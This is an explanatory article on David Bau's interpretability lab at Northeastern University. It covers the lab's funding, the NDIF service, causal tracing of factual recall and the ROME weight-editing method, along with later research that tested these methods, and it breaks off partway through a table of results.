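# Northeastern University's Interpretability Lab and Its Case for Open Access to AI Models

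## What is the Northeastern lab, and what does it study?

David Bau's research group at Northeastern University in Boston studies what happens inside artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image generators, as they turn an input into an answer. Researchers call this field interpretability. The group's best-known results concern language models: causal tracing, which locates the internal steps that matter when a model recalls a fact; ROME, which overwrites one such fact; and function vectors, lists of numbers that make a model perform a task. Bau also directs the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded service that lets outside researchers run experiments inside large models. He argues that independent AI research needs this kind of access.

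### People and money

Bau came to research late, after about twenty years as a software engineer. He studied mathematics at Harvard, and his master's work at Cornell led to a textbook on numerical linear algebra. He then worked on an early version of Internet Explorer at Microsoft before moving to Google, where he led the team that built Google Talk and later worked on image search. In 2015 he began a doctorate at MIT under the computer-vision researcher Antonio Torralba. He finished in 2021, spent a postdoctoral year in Martin Wattenberg's lab at Harvard, and joined Northeastern's Khoury College of Computer Sciences as an assistant professor in 2022.

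The same document lists eleven doctoral students and seven postdocs. Three of the postdocs have left, and one was due to arrive in October 2026. Bau's closest colleague at Northeastern is Byron Wallace, who works on language models in medicine and co-leads NDIF with Bau, Arjun Guha, Jonathan Bell and Carla Brodley. Outside the university, the most frequent collaborator on language models is Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Haifa, who co-wrote the fact-editing papers and a long survey of the field that appeared in March 2026.

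Most of the lab's money comes from two funders. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant for NDIF in 2024. NSF commits the money in stages, and HigherGov, a site that tracks federal awards, shows $6,191,643 committed under a four-year agreement, up from $1.6 million at the start. The other main funder is Open Philanthropy, a charitable grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, through its programme on risks from advanced AI. Its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists Bau among the recipients of a $14.5 million round in April 2022. It gave a further $562,128 that November, and its *Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research* (2024) records another $1,095,017 over two years. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, helped pay for the early work on facts. The lab's largest grant pays it to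 provide the open access it argues for, which is relevant when weighing its case.

### Why a trained network is opaque

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers that start out more or less random. A training program feeds the model text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts every weight slightly to improve the prediction, repeating this an enormous number of times. Engineers write the goal and the procedure for adjusting the weights, but nobody writes the rules that the finished weights carry out. A programmer can point to the line of code that applies the rate in a tax calculator, but a language model has no such line. Bau accordingly describes training as "blind optimization".

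Anyone who has the model can read the numbers inside it. In Northeastern Global News' *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2024), Bau compared the new service to an MRI scanner with perfect resolution: "We can read every single neuron at every single moment." Brain scientists have nothing like it. But reading the numbers doesn't reveal what they mean. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model that is tiny by present standards, has 1.5 billion weights, and none of them is labeled. "We fundamentally don't understand how these systems work," Bau told the same outlet.

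People who use a commercial chatbot face an additional obstacle, because the company returns the answer but doesn't reveal the computation behind it. Even if the company opened up its model, the meaning of the numbers inside would still be unclear. The lab's experiments investigate what those numbers mean, and NDIF exists because the experiments require access to a model's internals.

### One sentence on its way through a transformer

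Almost every large language model is a transformer, a design with a few repeating parts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced causal tracing and ROME, uses the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". This example shows all of those parts at work.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 XL makes seven: "The", "Space", "Need", "le", "is", "in" and "downtown". It swaps each token for a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers, that encodes the token and its position in the sentence. Those seven vectors then pass through 48 layers, one after another. At every layer each token has a current vector, its hidden state, and the layer adds two things to it:

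$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is the contribution of the layer's attention heads, and $m$ is the contribution of its multilayer perceptron (MLP). The hidden state is a running sum, so whatever an early layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it out. Hidden states and the other vectors a model computes while processing a prompt are called activations. Unlike the weights, which are fixed after training, activations change with every prompt.

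Attention heads move information between tokens. GPT-2 XL has 25 of them in each layer. For a given token, a head computes how much to draw from that token and each earlier one, then copies over a transformed mixture of their vectors. Information moves only forward, so the vector at "downtown" can receive information from "Needle", but not the reverse.

The MLP does the opposite job. It works on each token's vector separately, with no view of the others. It multiplies the vector by one matrix of weights, damps the negative results, and multiplies by a second matrix:

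$$m_i^{(l)} = W_{proj}\,\sigma\big(W_{fc}\,\gamma(a_i^{(l)} + h_i^{(l-1)})\big)$$

The symbol $\gamma$ stands for a rescaling step and $\sigma$ for the damping. ROME edits the matrix $W_{proj}$.

After the last layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. To write a longer text, it adds a token to the prompt and repeats the process.

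The network makes its prediction at the token "downtown", a word that suits any city. The only clue to which city it is comes three tokens earlier, at the end of "Space Needle". Somewhere in its 48 layers, the network has to combine the pieces of that name, link it to Seattle, and carry the link to the end of the sentence. The equations allow this to happen in a great many places, and no one can tell from them where it does.

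### Watching a network and interfering with it

One way to look for the place is to record activations and test what information they contain. A researcher can collect hidden states from thousands of prompts about landmarks and train a small classifier, called a probe, to guess the city from each one. If the probe guesses well from the hidden state at "le" in layer 10, that hidden state contains information about the city, but the model may not use it. The same hidden state might also let a probe guess the building's height, which has no bearing on the word after "downtown".

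Bau came to this distinction through work on image-recognition networks. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tried to name the units of such networks. A unit is one channel of a layer, and it produces a coarse map of where in the image it responds. They assembled pictures with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, from colours and textures to lamps and whole scenes, most of them outlined pixel by pixel. For each unit, they kept the strongest 0.5% of its responses and measured how much the responding regions overlapped with the outlines of each concept. The score was the area the two shared divided by the total area they covered, and anything above 0.04 counted as a match. This threshold is low, but the ranking of networks remained stable when it was changed. Among the units that human raters could interpret in the last convolutional layer of one network, they accepted 71%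 of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

The more telling experiment tested whether single units are any more meaningful than random mixtures of units. The team rotated the 256 units of one layer, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of the old ones. A rotation loses no information, and a network that undoes it classifies images exactly as well as before. But the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Training had aligned some of the original units with human concepts, though nobody had required it to.

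Researchers disagree about how far that goes in today's networks. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a post by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who argues that researchers have misread networks as more tangled than they are. Cammarata says that a neuron in one image network that responds to both cars and cats is responding to a V shape common to the two. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the post little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts current understanding of top models below 0.01%. Cammarata and Hilton could both be right, because a neuron can have a clear function while the computation it takes part in remains unexplained.

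*Network Dissection* relied only on observation, and Bau's next major project, *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), started from that weakness. It studied generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which generate images from random numbers. A GAN computes every object in an image from its internal vectors, so finding information about trees and doors in those vectors proves little. And a unit that activates wherever there is a tree might merely correlate with the tree without helping to produce it.

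So the team forced units on and off. They set a group of units to zero and had the network finish the picture, then set the same units to a high fixed value and had it finish again. The causal effect of the group on, say, trees is the average amount of tree in the second kind of picture minus the amount in the first:

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{on}})] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{off}})]$$

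where $U$ is the group of units, $c$ the kind of object, and $s_c$ a measure of how much of the image it fills. Objects tended to depend on several units together. Trying every combination was out of the question, so the researchers gave each unit a dial between 0 and 1 and let an optimizer find the setting with the largest effect. In a network that drew churches, switching off the resulting tree units removed trees and left the buildings standing, and the more units they switched off, the more trees went. They also found units behind visible glitches and got better pictures by silencing them. One caution is that another neural network did the measuring of trees, so its errors enter the scores.

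The same reasoning applies to the Space Needle example. A researcher runs the prompt, overwrites one activation, and lets the remaining layers finish. If the probability of "Seattle" falls, that activation made a difference, because nothing else changed. A causal claim requires comparing what happens with and without something, and watching a network shows only one of those cases. Networks are unusually well suited to this kind of experiment because a researcher can rerun the same input as often as needed with a single number changed, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy.

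Interventions can mislead too. The forced value may be one the network would never produce on its own, and a part that looks unimportant may have a backup that takes over when it fails. An intervention shows that a part matters to an output under the conditions of the test, and much of the later debate about the lab's work is about how much more can be concluded.

### From switching units off to rewriting a layer

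Forcing an activation changes one picture. In 2020 Bau, Steven Liu, Tongzhou Wang, Jun-Yan Zhu and Torralba published "Rewriting a Deep Generative Model", which instead changed the network's weights, affecting every picture it generates afterwards. Bau's summary describes a tool that let a user alter a high-level rule of an image generator by hand, without further training on a data set.

The idea behind it dates to 1972, when Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson each showed that a matrix can serve as a memory. The memory stores pairs of vectors, each made up of a key and its value. With a suitable matrix $W$, multiplying by a key gives approximately its value ($Wk \approx v$). The 2020 paper treated a layer of a modern network as this kind of memory and edited it. The method picks the key $k_*$ for the situation to change and the value $v_*$ that would give the desired result, then looks for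 a new matrix $\hat{W}$ with $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ that changes the other stored pairs as little as possible. In an image generator, the key might represent a spot in the scene and the value what the network draws there. Meng and colleagues credit this paper for the editing step in ROME, where the key represents "Space Needle" and the value represents what the model will predict about it.

### Who did what

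Some of the work that people often attribute to "the Bau lab" was done elsewhere. *Network Dissection* is an MIT paper, with Bolei Zhou as an equal first author. *GAN Dissection* came from MIT, IBM and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Both predate the Northeastern group by years, and the 2020 rewriting paper dates from Bau's time at MIT.

The lab did its fact-editing work jointly with researchers elsewhere. Bau, the only Northeastern author on the ROME paper, wrote it with Kevin Meng and Alex Andonian, who were at MIT, and Belinkov, who was at the Technion. Meng and Bau are joint first authors. Its successor MEMIT, which writes thousands of facts at once, adds a fifth author, Arnab Sen Sharma, one of Bau's doctoral students. A much-cited 2023 paper on a model that learned to track the board in the game Othello came mainly from Wattenberg's group at Harvard, with Bau as one of six authors.

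The function vectors paper, by contrast, grew out of the Northeastern group and its collaboration with Wallace. Its first author, Eric Todd, is Bau's student. NNsight, the software through which researchers use NDIF, also came from the group. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) lists twenty authors, all at Northeastern apart from a few with ties to two German universities.

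## How does causal tracing find where a model recalls a fact?

To find where GPT-2 XL recalls that the Space Needle is in Seattle, the lab corrupts the name "Space Needle" at the input, then restores one internal state at a time. If restoring a state brings back the answer "Seattle", that state carried information the answer depends on. The technique is based on causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. Jesse Vig, Belinkov and others had used it in 2020 to look for neurons behind gender bias in language models.

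### Three runs of one sentence

In the first, clean run, the researcher gives the model "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saves every hidden state. With seven tokens and 48 layers, that makes 336 vectors.

In the second run, the researcher uses the same sentence but corrupts the name by adding random noise to its embeddings, the vectors that initially represent its tokens. Meng and colleagues used Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary embeddings, and repeated the run with ten different noise samples. The words "is in downtown" stay intact and still indicate that a city comes next, but the model has lost much of the information about which one.

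The third run starts from the same corrupted name. At one token and one layer, the researcher replaces the hidden state with the value saved from the clean run, then lets the remaining layers compute as usual. This change can affect later states, but the researcher restores no other state directly. Repeating this for all 336 pairs of token and layer produces a map of the network with one number for each pair.

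That number is the indirect effect. Let $\mathbb{P}[o]$ be the probability of the right answer $o$ in the clean run, $\mathbb{P}_*[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $\mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean } h}[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run with the hidden state $h$ restored. The total effect (TE) of the corruption and the indirect effect (IE) of $h$ are then

$$\text{TE} = \mathbb{P}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o] \qquad\qquad \text{IE} = \mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean } h}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

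In an invented example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.90 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run, and 0.50 once the researcher restores the state at "le" in layer 15. The total effect is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 and the indirect effect of that state is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40, so restoring one vector recovers half of the probability lost to the noise. Some later papers report this fraction instead of the difference, because it makes different facts and models easier to compare.

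The indirect effects on a map don't add up to the total effect. The state at "le" in layer 16 contains most of what the layer 15 state contained, so restoring either one repairs much the same damage. The map shows which states the answer passes through, but not how much each one contributes separately.

### The early site and the late site

For the 2022 experiment, Meng and colleagues needed facts that GPT-2 XL could recall. They had the model complete prompts from CounterFact, their dataset of 21,919 records, and kept the prompts for which it produced the correct answer before any other capitalized word. They traced 1,000 of these. The correct token had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.47% in the corrupted ones, and they reported an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

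They first restored whole hidden states. Then they restored only what the MLPs, or only what the attention heads, had added to the running sum. A single layer's addition made almost no difference, so for these tests they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. The main average effects were:

| What they restored | At which token | In which layers | Average indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last of the subject | 15 | 8.7 points |
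| MLP contributions | Last of the subject | Ten, centred on 17 | 6.6 points |
| Attention contributions | Last of the subject | Ten | 1.6 points |
| Attention contributions | Last of the prompt | Ten, centred on 32 | about 8 points |

Restoring a single vector thus recovered almost half of the lost probability. The paper's main text puts this effect at 8.7 points, but an appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0% for the same spot, which would make the effect about 6.5 points.

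The map had two strong areas. The late site is in the last layers at the final token of the prompt, here "downtown". Any such experiment would find it, because restoring that token's last hidden state brings back the clean answer completely. The new finding was the early site, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, here "le". This position makes some sense, since "le" is the first token where the model has the whole name.

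### Cutting out the MLPs

The table shows that MLP outputs at the early site can bring an answer back, but not whether the hidden states there work through those MLPs or by some other route. To find out, Meng and colleagues restored a hidden state as before but held that token's MLP outputs at their values from the corrupted run. The restored state could still travel up the running sum, and attention heads could still copy from it, but it could no longer change those MLP outputs.

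When the MLPs were frozen, restored states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention heads instead produced no such pattern. This suggests that a low-layer state at "le" identifies the building but doesn't help much until the middle MLPs use it to look up something about the building, and that higher-layer states already contain the result.

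From this they hypothesized that each middle MLP layer takes in a vector that encodes a subject and outputs properties of that subject, that these outputs accumulate over several layers, and that attention heads in the high layers copy the sum to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. Tracing can't establish that, because it manipulates activations, and a stored fact would have to be in the weights. They tested it with ROME, which rewrites a fact in a single MLP layer.

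### Noise or a different name?

Causal tracing is still a standard tool. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, uses it as its worked example of attributing an output to a model's parts. But the maps it produces depend on several choices, starting with how to corrupt the input.

Meng and colleagues also tried corrupting the token after the subject as well as the subject itself, drawing noise that matched the mean and covariance of real embeddings, and replacing the Gaussian noise with uniform noise. The early site appeared each time, with somewhat smaller effects. The size of the noise mattered more. At one standard deviation instead of three, the model's predictions barely worsened, so there was too little damage to measure any repair.

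All of these variants still feed the model something unlike any real text. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared noise with a more natural corruption, swapping the subject for a similar one of the same length, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" became "The Colosseum is in". They built 145 pairs of such prompts and restored MLP layers at the subject's last token in GPT-2 XL. Noise produced the familiar peak around layer 16, but with swapped names the peak was 2 to 5 times lower and hardly stood out.

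The researchers suspected that noise does more than remove information about the subject, and tested this on a different task. GPT-2 small can complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary", using attention heads that look back at the right name and copy it. On ordinary sentences, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on that name. When the researchers swapped names, the heads still picked out the name that fitted the new sentence. When they added noise, the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the heads that direct their attention fully repaired the prediction after a swap, but recovered only about half the lost preference for the right name after noise, because the noise had also disrupted parts of the model that this restoration couldn't repair.

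This is a serious concern about noise, but it doesn't show that the early site is an artifact. Zhang and Nanda stop short of calling results from noise illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks the swap produced a sharper peak than noise did. The two methods also remove different information. When the Colosseum replaces the Eiffel Tower, the prompt is still about a famous landmark in a European city, so a restored state only has to supply what is particular to the Eiffel Tower.

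The lab has since adopted the swap. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau used it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) on Pythia-2.8b, a transformer somewhat larger than GPT-2 XL. Restoring MLP outputs, again in ten-layer windows, had an effect at the early site but not at the late one. This reproduces the 2022 pattern without adding noise, and is better evidence for the early site than the original robustness checks.

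Noise can also blur the map of which components matter. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead replaced the subject's embeddings with a fixed vector, trained so that the restored model would lose as little of the right answer's probability as possible. On GPT-2 XL, the average probability of the right answer fell from 30.6% to 8.7%, compared with 12.3% under noise. The map was also sharper, with large effects for a few components and almost none for most, whereas noise had given most components a small positive effect. Restoring attention in layers 30 to 34 at the last token of the prompt recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, which agrees well with the late site found in 2022.

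The results also depend on how researchers score the answer. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference to the probability. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the right answer's score minus a wrong answer's. They prefer it because a probability can't fall below zero, so once corruption has pushed it close to zero, it can't reveal components that hurt the right answer. The choice affects the results for the early site. With noise, the MLP effects at the subject's last token, summed over all layers, were 1.74 times those at its middle tokens when they scored by probability, but only 0.77 times when they scored by logit difference. The claim that recall happens specifically at the last token is therefore less secure than the claim that it happens somewhere in the subject.

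### One layer or ten?

The MLP result depends on restoring ten layers together. Zhang and Nanda tested the effect of this choice by restoring MLP layers one at a time and adding up the effects of neighbouring layers. If layers acted independently, the sum should roughly match the effect of restoring them together. Instead, the peak from joint restoration was 1.40 times the summed peak for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers produced a weak peak at layer 15.

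They offer two explanations. Restoring a block of layers may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them, or the layers may jointly do something that none of them does alone. Under either explanation, the result of restoring ten layers describes the whole block, so a heat map that plots it at the middle layer looks more precise than it is. This criticism only slightly weakens the hypothesis, which already supposes that the middle MLPs build up their answer over several layers. It is a stronger objection to naming a single layer where a fact resides.

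### What the average hides

A map averaged over 1,000 statements may not describe any one of them, and Meng and colleagues show several exceptions in an appendix. When GPT-2 XL names the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows", the first word of the name. When it gives the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the decisive token is "Mitsubishi", not "Electric". In one low-confidence case, no part of the subject's name was decisive, and the model's prediction that the person played the piano seemed to come from the word "performing" in the prompt.

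A model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has learned where she was born or because the name sounds Swedish, and only the first is recall. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined the 1,209 CounterFact statements that GPT-2 XL gets right, which they treat as the basis of the 2022 finding. They judged that 510 probably rested on shortcuts such as the sound of a name. In a separate check, they flagged 365 as unlikely to be memorized because their subjects were too obscure.

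They then built separate sets of prompts. For shortcuts, they used invented people, about whom the model can't have learned anything. For true recall, they kept only correct answers that stayed the same when the prompt was reworded, showed no sign of a shortcut, and concerned subjects popular enough on Wikipedia to have appeared often in the model's training data. Tracing pointed to the middle MLPs in true recall, as Meng and colleagues had proposed. In shortcuts and guesses, late MLPs at the prompt's final token mattered most. The original average had mixed these processes, but the hypothesis still held for true recall, which it was meant to explain.

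### Other transformers

Meng and colleagues found the early site in GPT-2 models of several sizes, GPT-J (6 billion weights) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, however, the first few attention layers at the subject's last token also had a clear effect.

Choe, Cho and colleagues traced 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025). The GPT and LLaMA families mostly followed the 2022 pattern. In Alibaba's Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on them, the earliest attention layers had large effects, and Choe and colleagues conclude that these models store much of their factual knowledge there.

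Choe and colleagues' own severing test, however, suggested that MLP layers matter more than attention layers. Freezing the most influential attention layers in Qwen-2.5-1.5B removed 8% of the indirect effect, while freezing the corresponding MLP layers removed 84%. They blame the test, arguing that information can bypass a blocked attention layer. They then ran a harsher test that set the outputs of five successive layers to zero. In most Qwen models, doing this to early attention layers substantially damaged recall.

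The lab had already suggested another explanation when it traced GPT-J for *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), the paper that introduced MEMIT. Early attention had a strong effect in that model too, and severing it again made little difference. The lab guessed that these layers recognize the subject's name and join its pieces together before the MLPs recall anything about it. If so, zeroing early attention would ruin recall even if those layers stored no facts. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the same process in another model, LLaDA-8B, where attention in the first layer assembles the state that the early MLPs then use. The lab's explanation accounts for both of the conflicting tests, but the question isn't settled for Qwen.

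### Mamba and other designs

The language model Mamba is a harder test because it has neither attention heads nor MLPs. Each layer is a block with two branches. One brings in information from earlier tokens through a "state-space" memory, which the model updates as it processes the text. The other is a gate that controls how much gets through. The block multiplies the outputs of the two branches, and an output matrix adds the result to the running sum.

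Sen Sharma and colleagues traced 400 facts in Mamba-2.8b. For example, they changed the subject of "Michael Jordan professionally played" to Pelé, then measured how far restoring each original hidden state moved the answer from soccer back to basketball. They found both an early and a late site. Up to layer 46, restoring a state had a strong effect at the subject's last token and very little at the end of the prompt. After that the pattern reversed, and restoring a state at the end of the prompt fully recovered the answer.

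The roles of the components carried over less well. The outputs of the state-space memory mattered only at the late site, much like attention in GPT. But no part of the block had a strong effect at the early site and none at the late one, as a transformer's MLPs do. The gate came closest, but its effects were very weak. When the team severed each path in turn, cutting the block's output did the most damage at the early site, but this is hard to interpret because it also cuts off both branches. So the 2022 hypothesis about where a model recalls a fact holds in Mamba, but no component clearly matches the role it gave to MLPs.

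Masked diffusion models are transformers that write by filling in hidden words anywhere in a text, and each token can draw on words to its right as well as its left. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) compared two of them with ordinary models of the same size. They found the early site in the same place, at the subject's last token and mainly in the MLPs, though it was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. This is a little surprising, because if the last token mattered only as the first one with access to the whole name, it would have no special role in a model where earlier tokens also have that access. Dream, one of the two diffusion models, started from Qwen's weights and could have inherited the pattern, but LLaDA was trained from scratch.

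Many recent large models replace each MLP with a set of smaller ones, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single expert accounts for the effect of restoring a layer. In a Qwen3 model with 128 experts per layer, one expert accounted for about half of the effect of the layer they studied. In Mixtral, which has eight experts per layer, the expert they singled out had less effect than the others active alongside it, and only the pair selected together stood out. They restored activations only at the final token of the prompt, so their results don't show whether the early site's effect is split among experts similarly.

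## How can one fact be rewritten in a model's weights?

ROME makes GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris by changing a single matrix in one layer. Meng and colleagues chose $W_{proj}$, the second matrix of an MLP, in one of the middle layers that causal tracing had identified. Unlike a restored activation, the change lasts and can affect every later prompt.

### A matrix as a memory

ROME treats $W_{proj}$ as the kind of key-value memory that Kohonen and Anderson described. In GPT-2 XL, a key $k$ is the vector of 6,400 numbers that the first half of the MLP produces for a token, and its value $v$ is the 1,600 numbers that the MLP then adds to the hidden state. (Attention heads also have "keys" and "values", which are unrelated.)

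One matrix can hold many pairs. Write the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$ and their values as the columns of $V$. A perfect memory $W$ would satisfy $WK = V$. With 6,400 input dimensions, a matrix can match at most 6,400 independent keys to arbitrary values. A layer that processes every token of every text meets far more keys than that, so they have to share directions and recall is only approximate. The best compromise, in the least-squares sense, is the matrix that minimizes the total squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$. That matrix satisfies

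$$WKK^T = VK^T$$

ROME assumes that ordinary training left $W_{proj}$ in roughly the state that minimizing this error would have produced, although GPT-2 XL was not explicitly trained to minimize it. Mor Geva and others had already described MLPs as key-value memories in 2021, with a separate key for each neuron. ROME instead treats the matrix as a whole.

### Deriving the edit

Suppose the researcher already has a key $k_*$ for the Space Needle and a value $v_*$ that leads the model to answer "Paris". As in the 2020 paper on image generators, the new matrix $\hat{W}$ must return $v_*$ exactly and disturb the old pairs as little as possible:

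$$\text{minimize } \|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

The standard tool for a problem like this is a Lagrange multiplier, which adds the constraint to the quantity being minimized. Here the constraint covers 1,600 output numbers, so the multiplier is a vector of that length, $\Lambda$:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 - \Lambda^T(\hat{W}k_* - v_*)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\hat{W}$ to zero gives $\hat{W}KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$. The old matrix satisfies $WKK^T = VK^T$, and subtracting that equation leaves $(\hat{W} - W)KK^T = \Lambda k_*^T$. Now write $C$ for $KK^T$ and multiply both sides by its inverse. Because $C$ is symmetric, the result is

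$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T \qquad \text{with} \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

Substituting the new matrix into the constraint gives the formula for $\Lambda$. The numerator is the value the memory should return minus the value it returns now, and the denominator is a single number. The edit adds the product of a column vector and a row vector, which is a matrix whose rows are all multiples of that row vector. Such a matrix has rank one, which is why the method is called Rank-One Model Editing.

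The formula no longer contains the old values $V$, and the old keys appear only inside $C$. The method depends on this, because nobody has a list of what GPT-2 XL has stored. $C$ summarizes which directions the keys use and how heavily. Meng and colleagues estimated it by running Wikipedia articles through the model and collecting 100,000 keys from every kind of token, not just names. An average over the sample works as well as a sum, since the scale of $C$ cancels out of the formula.

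The same equation shows that the edit changes the output for any other key $k$ by $\Lambda$ times the number $k_*^T C^{-1} k$. If that number is zero, the edit does not affect the subject that $k$ represents. Otherwise, some of the new fact leaks into that subject.

### An edit small enough to check by hand

If a memory has two inputs and two outputs, and $W$ and $C$ are both the identity matrix, each key returns itself. The edit should make the key $k_* = (1,0)$ return $v_* = (0,1)$.

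The gap is $v_* - Wk_* = (0,1) - (1,0) = (-1,1)$. The denominator is 1, so $\Lambda = (-1,1)$, and the new matrix is

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The key (1,0) now returns (0,1), as intended. The key (0,1) still returns (0,1), because it has no overlap with the edited key. But the key (1,1), which used to return (1,1), now returns (0,2), because it overlaps with the edited key and the whole change applies to it too. If (1,0) stands for the Space Needle, (1,1) might stand for another Seattle landmark that the edited model now also places in Paris.

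The matrix $C$ reduces this kind of damage to common keys by allowing more damage to rare ones. Suppose the memory has stored (1,1) three times and each of (1,0) and (0,1) once. Then $C$ has rows (4,3) and (3,4), and the same edit produces a matrix with rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). The key (1,1) now returns (0.75, 1.25), much closer to the original, but (0,1), which was unaffected before, returns (0.75, 0.25).

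### From a sentence to a key and a value

A researcher starts with a sentence and must convert it into the key and value used in the algebra. ROME has three steps, which Meng and colleagues carried out at layer 18 of GPT-2 XL.

To compute the key, the researcher runs text ending in "Space Needle" through the model and records the input to $W_{proj}$ at the last token of the name. That input depends on the preceding words, so the researcher repeats this with different short random passages in front of the name and averages the recorded inputs. Leaving the passages out lowered the method's overall score from 89.2 to 86.1.

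The value takes more work, because nobody knows in advance which 1,600 numbers mean "is in Paris". The researcher puts a trial vector $z$ in place of the MLP's output at that token and adjusts it by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the numbers in whichever direction reduces a penalty. The penalty has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = -\log \mathbb{P}_z[\,o_* \mid p\,] \;+\; D_{KL}\big(\mathbb{P}_z[\,\cdot \mid p'\,] \,\big\|\, \mathbb{P}[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\big)$$

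In the first part, $p$ is the prompt about the building's location, $o_*$ is "Paris", and $\mathbb{P}_z$ stands for the model's probabilities with $z$ in place. This part averages over the random passages and shrinks as "Paris" becomes more likely. In the second part, $p'$ is the prompt "Space Needle is a", and $D_{KL}$ measures how far the model's predictions have drifted from the original model's. Without this second part, the search might find a vector that makes the model predict "Paris" because it represents the Space Needle as a French city. The search runs for at most 20 steps and changes no weights.

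Finally, the researcher puts the key and the value into the formula and replaces $W_{proj}$ with the result. The whole edit took about two seconds on one graphics card.

The second part of the penalty doesn't always work. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model described the game as "a standard for Microsoft Office". Meng and colleagues call this essence drift. Edits also work in only one direction. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris doesn't change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". Changing that completion requires a separate edit.

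### What counts as a successful edit

It is easy to make an edit that only teaches the model to repeat one sentence. A useful edit should also work when the fact is reworded and should leave other facts unchanged, and Meng and colleagues tested for both in 2022.

They began with 10,000 records from zsRE, an existing question-answering dataset. Each record has a fact to insert, a rewording of it, and an unrelated fact. Efficacy is the share of inserted facts for which the right answer becomes the model's top prediction, and the paraphrase score is the same share for the rewordings. ROME reached 99.8% efficacy but scored slightly lower on rewordings than two rival editors trained specifically on zsRE data. The unrelated facts were nearly useless as a test. Every editor scored between 23% and 25% on them, compared with 24.2% for the unedited model, because a fact drawn at random is rarely close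 enough to the edited one to be affected.

They therefore built CounterFact, the dataset they also used for tracing. Each record contains a false statement to insert into the model, such as the Eiffel Tower being in another city. A false statement starts out unlikely, so the editor can't get credit for something the model had already partly learned. Each record also has two rewordings of the statement and ten prompts about neighbours, which are other subjects that share the original property. For the Eiffel Tower, these could include the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées.

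The CounterFact scores compare two answers. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and the paraphrase score applies the same test to rewordings. The neighbourhood score is the share of neighbour prompts for which the true answer is still ahead. The main results, in percent, were:

| Model | Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
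|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
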